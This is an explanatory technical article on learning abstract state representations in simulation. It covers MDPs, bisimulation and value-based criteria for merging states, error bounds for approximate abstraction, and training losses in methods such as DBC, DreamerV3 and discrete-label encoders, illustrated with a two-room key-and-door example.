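# Learning abstract state representations from simulation: methods, trial costs, checking and transfer

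## Abstract states, simulators and trials

A state abstraction is a rule for sorting the many situations a decision-making system can meet into a smaller number of groups, so that the system can treat every situation in a group alike. For example, "the cup is on the table" covers countless arrangements of cup, table and light, and leaves out nearly everything a photograph of the scene would record. Programs that plan or learn to act need such abstractions, which programmers long wrote by hand. Much research now tries to have programs learn them from experience, usually inside a simulator, a program that returns the next observation and reward for each action it receives.

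### States, observations and policies

The standard model of sequential decision-making is the Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) writes it as a tuple ⟨S, A, P, R, γ⟩. S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and R(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking that action in that state. The discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

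The agent is the program that chooses actions, and its policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. A good policy earns a high expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … . In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the shorter route has the higher return.

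In reinforcement learning, an agent finds a good policy by trial and error. It acts, receives rewards, and shifts its policy towards the actions that brought higher returns. It can start without knowing P or R, whereas a planner uses an existing model, written or learned, to search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal.

An environment step is one action and the environment's response to it. A trial, also called an episode, is one run from a start to an end, and its length is the number of environment steps in it. Comparing how much simulation two methods use requires both the number of trials and their length, since a thousand trials of ten steps take as much simulation as ten trials of a thousand steps.

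So far the agent has known which state it is in, but usually it receives only an observation, such as a camera image, produced by the latent state (the true hidden state of the environment). One latent state can produce many observations, as when the light in a room changes. An observation can also be ambiguous. Murphy gives the example of an image of a door, which could come from many places in a building. In *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding*, Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019) rule out this ambiguity by assuming a Block MDP, in which a small number of latent states produce all the observations and each observation can come from only one of them. When that assumption fails, a common remedy is to give the agent its last few observations together.

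An encoder is a learned map from observations to abstract states. An abstract state should keep what matters from the latent state and drop the rest. It may be a label, such as "number 3 of 4", or a short list of numbers. Theory papers on Block MDPs call this map a decoder, because it recovers the latent state from the observation.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) can also produce an encoder. It consists of two competing neural networks: a generator that turns random noise into samples such as images, and a discriminator that estimates the probability that a sample came from real data. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) compared the two networks to counterfeiters and police, who both improve by competing until nobody can tell counterfeit money from real money.

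### Two rooms, a key and a picture

A small invented environment illustrates these terms. A locked door joins two rooms of 50 cells each. The key is in the left room, and the agent can pass through the door only if it holds the key. At each step the agent moves one cell up, down, left or right, or picks up the key if they are in the same cell. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal cell in the right room. After every step the simulator returns an image of the whole scene, including a picture on the wall that the simulator chooses at random from 100 each time. The picture is a distractor because it changes but nothing in the task depends on it.

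In *Learning Plannable Representations with Causal InfoGAN*, Kurutach, Tamar and colleagues (2018) tested their method in an environment very similar to this one, with two rooms and a door that a particle can pass through only after visiting the key's location. Their observations were coordinates and a marker for the key rather than images, and there was no picture on the wall.

| Description | What it tells apart | Number |
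|---|---|---|
| Observation | cell, key, picture | 100 × 2 × 100 = 20,000 |
| State that matters for single moves | cell, key | 100 × 2 = 200 |
| State that matters for a planner with skills | room, key | 2 × 2 = 4 |

These counts are upper limits. If every trial starts in the left room and the agent cannot put the key down, it never stands in the right room without the key, so 50 of the 200 states and 5,000 of the 20,000 images never occur.

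Going from 20,000 states to 200 loses nothing, because a good policy doesn't need the picture. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of proofs about how much data learning needs, gives the general result that a Block MDP with a good encoder can be treated as an ordinary table with one row per latent state. With five actions, the agent has 1,000 state-action pairs to learn about instead of 100,000.

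Reducing the 200 states to four is riskier. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, shows how to build a smaller MDP by merging states into groups. Each state in a group has a weight, the weights in a group add up to 1, and the chance of moving from one group to another is the weighted average of the individual states' chances. Suppose that exactly one cell of the left room touches the door, the agent holds the key, and all 50 cells have equal weight. In the merged model, the action "right" then has a 1 in 50 chance of leading into the right room. In the real environment, the chance is 1 from the cell beside the door and 0 from the other 49. A policy that depends only on room and key also has to choose moves in the same way in every cell of the room, so it cannot steer towards the door. More generally, Abel points out that an agent cannot learn a good policy if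 the abstract states cannot express it.

The four states are enough if the agent has a set of skills. A skill is a ready-made routine that runs for many steps, such as "fetch the key", "go through the door" or "go to the goal", and it can steer the agent from whatever cell it occupies. The room and whether the agent has the key then determine which skills can run and where each one leads, so the whole task becomes a plan of three skills. The right abstraction of the two rooms therefore depends on how the agent acts. Two hundred states suit an agent that chooses single moves, but a planner with skills needs far fewer.

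### Why planners need abstract states, and why writing them by hand is hard

*From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2018) gives the example of a hungry student who plans lunch footstep by footstep, while predicting the gigabytes of images they would see on the way to the restaurant. No planner can work like that over any distance. In the two rooms, a route of 20 single moves is one of 5²⁰ possible sequences, about 95 trillion, while a plan of three skills is one of 27. Good search algorithms avoid most of that enumeration by merging routes that arrive at the same state, but they have to detect that the state is the same. When the picture changes at random, two routes to the same cell will usually end in different images.

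A planner could instead use a network that predicts future images directly. Kurutach and colleagues object that such networks tend to model too much pixel-level detail and are far from accurate over longer periods. Classical planning programs, by contrast, reason very effectively about facts like "cup on table", but those facts are hard to obtain.

Someone has to decide which facts to include, and some objects have no obvious list. A position and an orientation describe a cup well enough for most purposes. But a rope can bend anywhere along its length, and it is hard to say which of its shapes a planner should treat as the same. Kurutach and colleagues use rope as their example of a state that is difficult to specify by hand. Each fact also needs a test that connects it to the sensors. A test for whether a cup is on the table, for example, has to handle a cup standing on a saucer and a cup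 that a gripper is holding a millimetre above the surface.

Konidaris and colleagues take this further with the example of a door. A robot's camera delivers pixel values. The idea that a door can be open or closed, the boundary between the two, and the decision to distinguish them at all are an "invented abstraction" rather than properties of the pixels. The same holds for Echchahed and Castro's example of a self-driving car. The car needs the state of the traffic lights and the positions and speeds of other vehicles, but not the colour of the buildings. Engineers in robotics and driving often still choose what to include themselves.

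None of this is a problem in the two-room example, where a programmer could quickly write down "room" and "key". The example is useful because the right answer is known, so one can compare a learned encoder with it.

### Why the learning happens in simulators

Learning an encoder and a policy together can take a great many trials, and physical trials are slow. A robot that completed one trial a minute, day and night, would need almost two years to complete a million. A thousand simulated robots running at the same speed would need about 17 hours.

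Such parallel runs are common. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reports that modern simulators use graphics processors to run thousands of robots at once, faster than real time, while data collection in the physical world is limited by the price of hardware, the need for human supervision and the difficulty of automation. Simulation is also safer, because an untrained policy acts more or less at random. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of training data for robots that handle objects, lists limited safety risk and no hardware wear among the advantages of simulated data.

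Repeatability matters for learning abstractions. In a laboratory, lighting, background and sensor noise all affect the data, and *A Survey* (2025), a review of physical simulators and world models (learned models that predict what follows from an action), notes that controlling them takes careful design of the whole scene. A simulator can put the agent back in the same cell with the same key and change only the picture. If the encoder's output changes, the encoder has kept something it should have dropped. Simulators can also report the privileged state, which is the true simulator state that a deployed system will not have. For robots, this includes the exact poses of objects and which surfaces are touching.

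A simulator only approximates the world. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can score very well in simulation by exploiting errors in the simulator's model, and then fail on the real machine. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* lists deformable objects and liquids among the cases where simulated physics is weakest. Rope is one of these deformable objects, and it is also the object for which people most need a learned description.

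### Where the idea comes from

The oldest strand is state aggregation. Abel traces it to work by Fox, by Whitt, and by Bertsekas and Castanon on approximating dynamic programming, which can compute an exact best policy when the model is known and small enough. Merging states makes the problem smaller, and they studied how much value the merged solution loses. Dean and Givan later gave an algorithm that groups states by bisimulation, a condition under which grouped states have matching rewards and matching chances of reaching each group. McCallum's U-Tree algorithm used statistical tests during learning to decide which factors of the state to keep. In the two rooms, such tests should discard the picture if it is already a separate variable, but it isn't one when the input is an image.

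Another line of work starts from skills. Konidaris and colleagues describe three versions of a task in which a robot must fetch a key and open a lock: on a small grid, on a much larger grid, and with a real robot and all its sensors. Once the robot has skills for approaching the key and the lock, picking up the key and using it, the same four yes-or-no variables are enough for every version: whether the robot is near the key, whether it is next to the lock, whether it holds the key, and whether the lock is open. These variables allow up to 16 combinations, while the two-room example needs only two variables. The skills handle the complexity of the sensors and motors, leaving only the difficulty of the task itself.

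Their method uses this observation to construct symbols for planning. A planner has to know whether a sequence of skills can run, so the symbols it needs are those that describe where each skill can start and where it ends. Each symbol names a set of low-level states and includes a test for whether the current state belongs to that set. For a simulated playroom with a 33-dimensional state space, the resulting description let an off-the-shelf planner find a solution in milliseconds. A physical robot learned its own symbols from depth scans, map positions and joint angles, including one for whether a cupboard door was open.

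The method's main limit is that it assumes the skills already exist. Later work has tried to remove this assumption. *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025) presents a system that derives the symbols from raw demonstrations of a task, then uses them to break the task into pieces and learn a skill for each.

Deep learning changed the starting point from a list of variables to raw images. The first successes trained a single network to go from pixels to actions, with no separate encoder. According to Echchahed and Castro, such end-to-end methods use data less efficiently as environments grow more complex, and even minor changes in the environment can disrupt them, which is why much recent research treats learning the encoder as a separate problem. Du and colleagues studied this problem theoretically. Under their assumptions, the number of samples their algorithm needs depends on the number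 of latent states, the length of a trial and the complexity of the encoder, but not explicitly on the number of possible observations, which may be infinite. Kurutach and colleagues developed Causal InfoGAN, which uses a GAN and needs no reward signal. In the two-room example, the algorithm of Du and colleagues would aim to recover all 200 latent states, whereas in the simplest version of Causal InfoGAN the designer fixes the number of abstract states before training.

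## Deciding what the abstraction must keep

How many abstract states an encoder should output for the two rooms, whether 200, four, or some other number, depends on what two observations must have in common before the encoder may merge them. A strict rule leaves the agent more to learn because the encoder merges little, while a rule that is too loose lets the encoder merge observations that call for different actions. Echchahed and Castro describe a good representation as a balance between these two failures.

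*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorts earlier rules for merging states into five criteria. The main three, from strictest to loosest, require merged states to have the same rewards and transitions, the same optimal action values, or just the same optimal action.

### Same rewards and transitions

The strict end of this scale is bisimulation, which Huang, Freed and Choset (2026), in *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models*, write as two conditions. A grouping of states is a bisimulation if any two states s₁ and s₂ in the same group satisfy

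R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a) for every action a, and

P(C | s₁, a) = P(C | s₂, a) for every action a and every group C.

Here P(C | s, a) is the probability of landing in group C, the sum of P(s′ | s, a) over all states s′ in C. The two states may lead to different successors, as long as both states reach each group with the same probability.

Two images of the two rooms can show different pictures on the wall but have the agent in the same cell and the key in the same place. Every action earns the same reward in both images and moves the agent to the same cell, and the simulator picks the next picture at random regardless of the current one. Both conditions hold, so bisimulation drops the picture. It would also drop a picture that changed slowly, like a film playing on a screen, because the groups don't depend on the picture.

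The cells, however, can all end up in separate groups. Suppose each room has five rows of ten cells, with the goal in the top right corner of the right room, a door in the middle of the wall between the rooms, and trials that end at the goal. An agent in the right room with the key can then be in any of 49 cells besides the goal. Putting every state in its own group always satisfies both conditions, so the useful bisimulation is the coarsest one. An algorithm can find it by starting with a single group and splitting it wherever a condition fails. The first split separates the cell to the left of the goal, where "right" earns 1, and the cell below the goal, where "up" earns 1. The cells one move away from either of those two split next, since their neighbours now belong to different groups. The splitting continues across the room until each of the 49 cells has its own group.

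This strictness allows results proved from the abstract states alone, such as that an agent can never enter a certain unsafe group of states, to carry over to the original system. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Luo and Baltieri, 2026) gives general conditions under which such results transfer between the two systems. It treats an encoder as a structure-preserving map, which means that moving one step and then encoding must give the same result as encoding and then moving one step in the abstract system. When the system's output is its reward, this requirement amounts to the two conditions above. Safety properties, value functions and measures of similarity between states then all transfer by the same argument, whereas earlier papers proved each case from scratch. The paper unifies the existing criteria and does not add a new one.

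### Same action values, or only the same action

The optimal action value Q*(s, a) is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. The second criterion merges two states if Q* is the same in both for every action.

A cell three columns to the left of the goal and one row below it is four moves from the goal, and so is a cell one column to the left and three rows below. With γ = 0.99, "up" and "right" are worth 0.970 in either cell, "down" and "left" are worth 0.951, and a pointless attempt to pick something up is worth 0.961. The criterion therefore merges the two cells. Bisimulation keeps them separate, because one move up puts an agent from the first cell against the top wall, while an agent from the second still has room above it. Under the criterion, the 49 cells fall into 34 groups.

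A looser variant groups states by only their best action and its value, which gives 17 groups if the agent breaks ties by going right whenever it can. Grouping states by best action alone gives two groups, "right" and "up".

The abstraction that merges 49 cells into two groups can be useless for finding the policy in the first place. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, set out which criteria are safe for planning and for Q-learning. Planning in the abstract model yields an optimal policy under every criterion except the last, which requires merged states to share only the best action. Q-learning, which updates estimates of action values after each step, finds an optimal policy under bisimulation and under equal action values. If merged states share only the best action and its value, the estimates may never settle, although the policy they imply is still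 optimal. If merged states share the best action alone, Q-learning can settle on a suboptimal policy.

This can happen at a fork in a corridor. The left branch ends in a reward of 10. The right branch ends in a reward of 1, and the agent collects a coin worth 0.5 on the way in. The best action inside either branch is "forward", so the last criterion merges the two branches. The merged branch has a single value, which leaves the coin as the only difference between left and right for a planner at the fork. The planner therefore goes right and earns 1.5 instead of 10. Adding the value of the best action to the criterion would have kept the branches separate.

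However, an abstraction that merges only states with equal action values can keep too much. In a grid task from Walsh and colleagues, the agent has a position, a colour and a counter, and one of its actions changes the colour for a penalty that depends on the current colour. The colour doesn't affect what the agent should do, but an abstraction based on Q* has to keep it because the penalty for that useless action varies with it. An abstraction based on the best action and its value keeps only the two position coordinates. The loosest criterion keeps only one coordinate, and planning with it fails.

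Some criteria depend on a particular agent rather than the best possible one. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026), for example, judges an abstraction by how well a fixed agent built on a large language model performs with it. This test doesn't require access to transition probabilities or a reward for each state, but it doesn't guarantee that the abstraction will work for a different agent.

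### Why room and key need skills

None of this yet justifies the four-state description by room and key. Only one cell on the left adjoins the door, so merging all 50 breaks the second bisimulation condition. The description is not Markov for single moves either. An agent that picked up the key one step ago must be in the key's cell, and unless that cell adjoins the door, the agent cannot pass through on its next move. An agent that has carried the key for ten steps could be anywhere in the room. Both agents are in the same state under this description, but their chances of passing the door on the next move differ.

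Huang and colleagues replace single actions in the definition with skills. Merged states must then offer the same skills, and each skill must have the same expected discounted reward while it runs and the same discounted chance of ending in each group. If a skill z takes τ steps, the last of these quantities is

K(C | s, z) = E[γ^τ · 1{z ends in C}],

the probability of ending in C with each outcome weighted by γ^τ, so that slower arrivals count for less.

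Each of the three skills in the two rooms ends in the same cell wherever it starts, so room and key satisfy all the conditions if γ = 1. With discounting they satisfy them only roughly, because the skills take longer from some cells than from others. At γ = 0.99, for example, fetching the key is weighted by 0.98 from two steps away and by 0.89 from 12 steps away. The four states are therefore an exact abstraction for planning to reach the goal, but only an approximate one if the time taken to reach it also matters.

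The same paper contains a proof that joining skills end to end never requires a planner to make finer distinctions, and may allow coarser ones. To test this on learned abstractions, Huang and colleagues trained models of a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, with skills lasting between 5 and 20 steps, and limited how many bits the abstract state could carry. As they tightened the limit, planning failed first with 5-step skills and last with 20-step skills. In one comparison, abstract states for 20-step skills carried 56 bits and accounted for 98% of the variation in the robot's position. Those for 5-step skills carried 121 bits but accounted for only 90%, because they used more of their capacity for the joints and their speeds. The theorem concerns long skills composed of shorter ones, and the trained skills did not have to take that form, so the experiment supports the general idea more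 than the theorem.

*Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions* (Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues, 2020) describes combinations of state abstractions and multi-step skills that are guaranteed to preserve a near-optimal policy.

### The price of merging states that are only nearly alike

Exact matches are rare outside tidy grids. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, generated random environments with 100 states, and no two states had identical optimal action values. They therefore allow a tolerance ε, and merge two states only if |Q*(s₁, a) − Q*(s₂, a)| ≤ ε for every action a. If V*(s) is the best achievable return from state s, and V(s) is the return from following the abstract model's best policy in the real environment, their result is

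V*(s) − V(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)² for every state s.

The proof has three steps.

1. Merging introduces an error of at most ε at each step of lookahead. With discounting, these errors add up to at most ε/(1 − γ), so every action value in the abstract model is within that distance of the true one.
2. The abstract model may overrate a poor action by ε/(1 − γ) and underrate the best one by as much. A single wrong choice can therefore cost up to 2ε/(1 − γ).
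3. The agent may make such a choice at every step. Summing the discounted costs contributes another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

Rewards in this result lie between 0 and 1 per step, so the largest possible return is 1/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the policy loses at most 2 out of a possible 10. With the same ε and γ = 0.99, the bound is 200, which guarantees nothing because the largest possible return is 100. The bound is informative only if ε is below (1 − γ)/2, which is 0.005 when γ = 0.99. In the two rooms, the agent earns 1 only once, so no return can exceed 1 and even the bound of 2 is uninformative.

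The pessimism of such a bound can be justified, because in the two rooms even a small tolerance can keep the agent from ever reaching the goal. Suppose the agent is in the key's cell, 20 moves from the goal, either with or without the key. With γ = 0.99, "pick up" has the same value in both states, about 0.818. A step towards the door is worth 0.826 with the key and 0.802 without it, since the agent without the key has to come back. No action value differs by more than 0.025. If the two states are merged at that tolerance, the agent has to take the same action in both. If that action is "pick up", the agent takes the key and then keeps picking up for ever. If it is a move, the agent leaves without the key every time. In both cases it never reaches the goal, so a tolerance of 0.025 reduces the return from about 0.82 to zero.

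Abel and colleagues saw a similar sharp drop in Taxi, a standard grid task in which the agent drives passengers to their destinations. With γ = 0.95 and ε between 0.02 and 0.025, merging reduced the number of states without lowering the return, although the bound at ε = 0.02 allows a loss of 16 out of 20. Beyond 0.025, the return fell sharply. They attribute this to the task's goal, because the agent can't earn any reward once the abstraction lacks a fact it needs to reach that goal. In their random environments, where many policies are nearly as good as the best, the return declined gradually. For a task with a key, testing the resulting policy in the original environment is therefore safer than trusting either the bound or a small value of ε.

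There is also something circular about merging by Q*, because anyone who knows Q* has already solved the task. Abel and colleagues did solve each task before merging its states. Rewards and transitions are easier to estimate in advance, but the bound for merging on those is much looser:

V*(s) − V(s) ≤ 2ε · [1 + γ(|S| − 1)] / (1 − γ)³,

where |S| is the number of original states and ε limits the differences in reward and in the chance of reaching each group. For 200 states, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, it comes to about 3,600 out of a possible 10. *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* adds bounds for approximate bisimulation, and treats it as slightly coarser than the "model irrelevance" of Li and colleagues, although many authors use the two terms interchangeably. The loss also depends on how one carries the abstract policy back to the original states,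 and a more careful method than plain copying has a strictly better guarantee.

### How many bits a task needs

One can also look for the best trade-off between compression and value, rather than fixing a tolerance in advance. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) does this with tools from the theory of lossy compression. The rate is the number of bits that the abstract state carries about the original one, and the distortion is the damage done by merging states. If all are equally likely, telling apart the 20,000 images of the two rooms takes 14.3 bits, the 200 combinations of cell and key 7.6 bits, and the four combinations of room and key 2 bits. Dropping the picture therefore saves 6.6 bits with no distortion. Any further saving causes some distortion if the agent chooses single moves.

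Rosas compresses actions as well as states, and minimises

I(S̄; S) + λ · I(Ā; S, A | S̄) + β · D.

The first term is the number of bits the abstract state S̄ keeps about the state S. The second, weighted by λ, is the number of further bits the abstract action Ā keeps about the state and the action A. D is the average distortion, which one can measure with a graded form of bisimulation that adds the difference in reward to the discounted difference in where the actions lead. Some training methods use the same kind of distance as a loss. A small β favours compression and gives a coarse abstraction, which becomes finer as β increases.

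A suitable β can change during learning. Rosas proves that the error in the estimated values is at most

(learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ),

where the learning error measures how far the agent still is from solving the abstract problem. At the start this term dominates, and extra detail would only slow the agent down. Once it has shrunk to the size of the abstraction error, further practice at the same resolution achieves little, so the method increases β and continues with a finer abstraction.

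One of the test tasks, DoorKey, closely resembles the two rooms. The agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Ordinary bisimulation merged none of its states, as expected from the analysis of the 49 cells. A more flexible version that can match "left" in one state with "right" in its mirror image reduced the 1,165 state-action pairs to 20% of that number. The adaptive method first reached optimal performance at an effective size of 13%. It compressed further than the exact methods because it is allowed to misjudge values as long as the resulting policy is correct. All the tests used tasks small enough to write out as a table, and Rosas leaves the extension to sampled experience for later work. With images, someone would first have to estimate the distortion from data, which is much of the difficulty an encoder is supposed to remove.

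### Keeping enough to rebuild the observation

All the criteria so far depend on the agent's actions or rewards. An encoder can instead keep enough information to rebuild the image the agent saw. A second network, called an image decoder, rebuilds it from the abstract state. In the two-room example, such an encoder has to keep the picture, so it can need up to 20,000 abstract states.

*Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) places this approach in the same hierarchy. If the observation reveals the full state, an abstract state that is enough to rebuild the observation is also enough to predict rewards, next abstract states and optimal action values, but the reverse does not hold. Predicting the next observation is a slightly different requirement from rebuilding the current one. In the two rooms, the next picture is random whatever the current one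 is, so a perfect predictor could drop the current picture. If the pictures were frames of a film, the predictor would have to keep the current frame, because it helps to predict the next.

Reconstructing the observation gives the encoder something to learn before any reward arrives. An encoder that maps every image to the same abstract state can predict its own next output perfectly, which is why bisimulation also needs the reward condition. But until the agent first reaches the goal, every reward it has seen is zero, so a single abstract state for all images still fits the data.

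Ni and colleagues found that the best prediction target depended on the task. They trained agents to control simulated bodies and added between 16 and 256 dimensions of pure noise to the observations. As the noise grew, agents that predicted the next observation deteriorated much faster than agents that predicted the next abstract state. Agents that learned only action values did worse than both, although their abstraction has to keep the least and they have no reason to model the noise, so an abstraction that needs to keep less is evidently not always easier to learn. On 20 grid tasks with clean observations and a reward only for success, predicting the next observation worked best, followed by predicting the next abstract state.

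Ni and colleagues therefore recommend predicting abstract states when observations are noisy, and predicting observations when rewards are sparse. They call this guidance preliminary, and none of their tests used images. The two rooms have a distractor and a single late reward, so the recommendations conflict there.

The criteria compare as follows.

| Criterion | What it keeps | What it loses | When to choose it |
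|---|---|---|---|
| Enough to rebuild the observation | Everything visible, including the picture | Almost nothing | Rewards are rare and the images contain few distractors |
| Bisimulation for single moves | Rewards and the chances of reaching each group; in the two rooms, cell and key | Distractors | Images are full of distractors, and a planner will use the abstract model |
| Bisimulation for skills | Which skills can run, where they end and what they earn; in the two rooms, room and key | Details that the skills handle, such as the exact cell | Reliable skills exist and the task is long |
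| Same optimal action values | The value of every action, including bad ones | Differences in where actions lead, if the values agree | There is one fixed task, and the agent learns values without planning |
| Same best action and value | What to do and how good the situation is | The values of inferior actions | The smallest model that is still safe for planning is needed |
| Same best action | What to do | How good the situation is | A good policy already exists and only needs compressing |
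| Any of these with a tolerance | Differences larger than ε | Small differences, some of which may be essential | Few states match exactly, and one can test the resulting policy in the original environment |

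## Learning the abstraction with reinforcement learning

The criteria above describe a finished encoder, but an agent in training has no table of rewards and transition probabilities to check its encoder against. It has only the steps it has taken so far, which it chose with a policy that was still poor. Reinforcement learning methods therefore turn a criterion into a loss, which measures how far the networks' outputs on past steps are from some target, and gradually adjust the networks to reduce the loss.

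### The training loop

Most methods run the same loop and differ mainly in the loss that trains the encoder. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020) write out this loop for their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*. A slightly more general version follows.

1. The encoder φ turns the current observation o into an abstract state x = φ(o), and the policy picks an action a based on x.
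2. The simulator returns a reward r and the next observation o′.
3. The agent adds (o, a, r, o′) to a replay buffer, which is a memory of past steps.
4. The agent draws a random batch of steps from the buffer and uses it to update the policy, the encoder and the world model.
5. The agent returns to step 1 with the updated networks.

DBC updates the three components in turn because training them with a single loss was less stable. The buffer stores raw observations because the encoder keeps changing, so an abstract state saved early in training would soon be out of date.

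The encoder limits what information the policy can use, but it can learn only from places the policy has visited. If the early policy never picks up the key in the two rooms, the buffer contains no image of an agent with the key, so the encoder can't learn that the key matters, whatever loss is used.

### Reward and value alone

The simplest option is to train the encoder with the loss that Q-learning uses anyway:

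(Q(φ(o), a) − [r + γ · max Q(φ(o′), a′)])²,

where the maximum is over the next action a′. The target in square brackets is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Training adjusts the encoder together with Q, so the encoder learns to keep whatever the action values depend on. This is the "same optimal action values" criterion in the form of a loss. The picture on the wall has no effect on the targets, so the encoder has no reason to keep it.

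The weakness is that rewards carry little information, and none until the agent first reaches the goal. Even after that, neighbouring cells have very similar values. With γ = 0.99, a cell 20 moves from the goal is worth 0.826 and a cell 21 moves away is worth 0.818. Merging them adds less than 0.0001 to the squared error, so training on this loss does little to make the encoder distinguish them. Echchahed and Castro consider reward prediction most useful where rewards are not sparse, and even more useful when combined with predicting the next abstract state.

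### Rebuilding the observation

An image decoder avoids this shortage by supplying a target at every step. The best-known agents that learn this way are the Dreamer agents. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the third version, DreamerV3, which learned more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. Its world model is a recurrent state-space model, a group of networks that carries a memory h from step to step:

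- memory: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
- encoder: xₜ ~ q(xₜ | hₜ, oₜ)
- predictor: x̂ₜ ~ p(xₜ | hₜ)
- outputs computed from hₜ and xₜ: the reward, whether the trial continues, and the rebuilt image

The sign ~ means that the model samples from the probabilities the network outputs. The pair (hₜ, xₜ) serves as the abstract state. The predictor estimates xₜ from memory alone, so it can replace the encoder when the model simulates future steps without images.

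The loss at each step is

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 · L_rep.

L_pred is the error in the rebuilt image, the reward and the continuation signal. L_dyn and L_rep both equal max(1, KL[q ‖ p]), where the KL divergence measures how far the predictor's probabilities are from the encoder's. L_dyn trains the predictor to match the encoder, while L_rep, with a tenth of the weight, trains the encoder to be easier to predict. The floor of 1 nat (about 1.44 bits) switches both terms off once the divergence falls below it. Without the floor, the encoder could minimise them by dropping most of the information in the image.

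The policy then learns from trajectories that the model generates. Each trajectory starts from a stored observation and has a prediction horizon of 16 steps, and a value network estimates the rewards beyond that. On 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues tested which signal mattered by preventing either the image loss or the reward and value losses from shaping the abstract state. Performance depended mostly on the image loss.

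This is a strength when rewards are rare, but it also makes larger objects in the image count for more. Suppose an image of the two rooms has 64 × 64 pixels, of which the wall picture covers 400 and the key covers 4. If the error per pixel is the same, leaving out the picture adds 100 times as much to the loss as leaving out the key. The simulator draws the picture at random from 100, so if the encoder keeps it, the best possible predictor has a KL divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats. With the weight of 0.1, this adds 0.46 to the loss. Leaving the picture out would add 4 even if the average squared error over its 400 pixels were only 0.01. The encoder will therefore keep the picture, and if space runs out it will lose the key first.

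*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a second cause. Dreamer's loss treats each image as depending only on the current abstract state, so that state must also include anything in earlier images that helps predict later pixels, such as which film is playing in the background.

### Predicting the next abstract state, and collapse

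A world model can skip the pixels and predict only the next abstract state. An agent from 2019 shows clearly what goes wrong and how to prevent it. François-Lavet, Bengio and colleagues, in *Combined Reinforcement Learning via Abstract Representations*, built it for environments in which each action has a certain outcome, and trained one encoder with several losses at once:

- value: the Q-learning loss above
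- reward: (r − ρ(x, a))², where ρ is a learned reward model
- end of trial: a similar loss for predicting the discount factor, which is zero when a trial ends
- transition: ‖x + τ(x, a) − x′‖², where τ is the predicted change in the abstract state
- spread: exp(−C‖x₁ − x₂‖) for randomly chosen pairs of stored states, with an extra share of successive ones
- limit: a penalty on any component of x outside the range from −1 to 1

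An encoder that outputs the same x for every image makes the transition loss exactly zero, a failure called representation collapse. The reward loss opposes this, but only weakly if rewards are rare. If one stored step in 1,000 has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, a model with a collapsed encoder can predict the average reward of 0.001 for every step, with a mean squared error of only about 0.001. François-Lavet and colleagues found that information disappeared mainly from states many steps from any reward.

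The spread loss penalizes collapse. With C = 5, for example, it is 1 for two identical abstract states and 0.08 for two that are 0.5 apart. The limit stops the encoder from reducing this loss by making its outputs ever larger.

The first test was a small labyrinth without any reward, so the encoder learned only from the transition, spread and limit losses. It used 5,000 random moves to learn a two-dimensional map that reflected the labyrinth's layout. A standard method for plotting images by visual similarity produced no meaningful map, because it ignores which images follow one another. When an image decoder replaced the spread and limit losses, the abstract states were not diverse enough. In a second test, the agent moved a paddle to catch falling blocks in images of 36 × 36 pixels. Three numbers describe that game completely, and the agent learned a three-dimensional abstraction. It caught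 every block after 50,000 training steps. It chose each action by looking several steps ahead in the learned model and adding up the value estimates from every depth.

Neither test had a distractor, and the spread loss could lead the encoder to represent one. It pushes apart the encodings of any two stored images, including two that differ only in the picture on the wall. If the picture is random, the transition loss opposes this because the model can't predict it. If the pictures were frames of a film, the model could learn to predict them, so the encoder could include the film and satisfy both losses.

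### Turning images into a short list of labels

The abstract states in the labyrinth were points on a plane. A classical planner works more easily with a table of numbered states. In 2020, Biza, Platt and colleagues, in *Learning Discrete State Abstractions With Deep Variational Inference*, trained the encoder and the table together. The encoder outputs a point x, as before, and a hidden Markov model explains the points. This model assumes that there are K hidden labels, each producing a cluster of points, and that a table for each action gives the probability of moving from one label to another. The training objective, which the method maximises, is

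log p(Q | x, a) − β · log [q(x | o) · q(x′ | o′) / p(x, x′ | a)].

The first term is high when a linear network can predict the action values from the encoder's output. The second is higher when pairs of successive points fit the clusters and the table. A larger β gives the second term more weight.

The test grid had 30 rows and three columns, and every action in the right column earned 1. Only the column matters, so three labels are enough. The method was allowed six and spread them over the three true groups, and the result was still a bisimulation. Nobody knows the right number of labels, K, in advance, so it helps that a K that is somewhat too large does little harm. For a new goal, the agent rewrites the rewards for each label and solves the small table again, with no further training.

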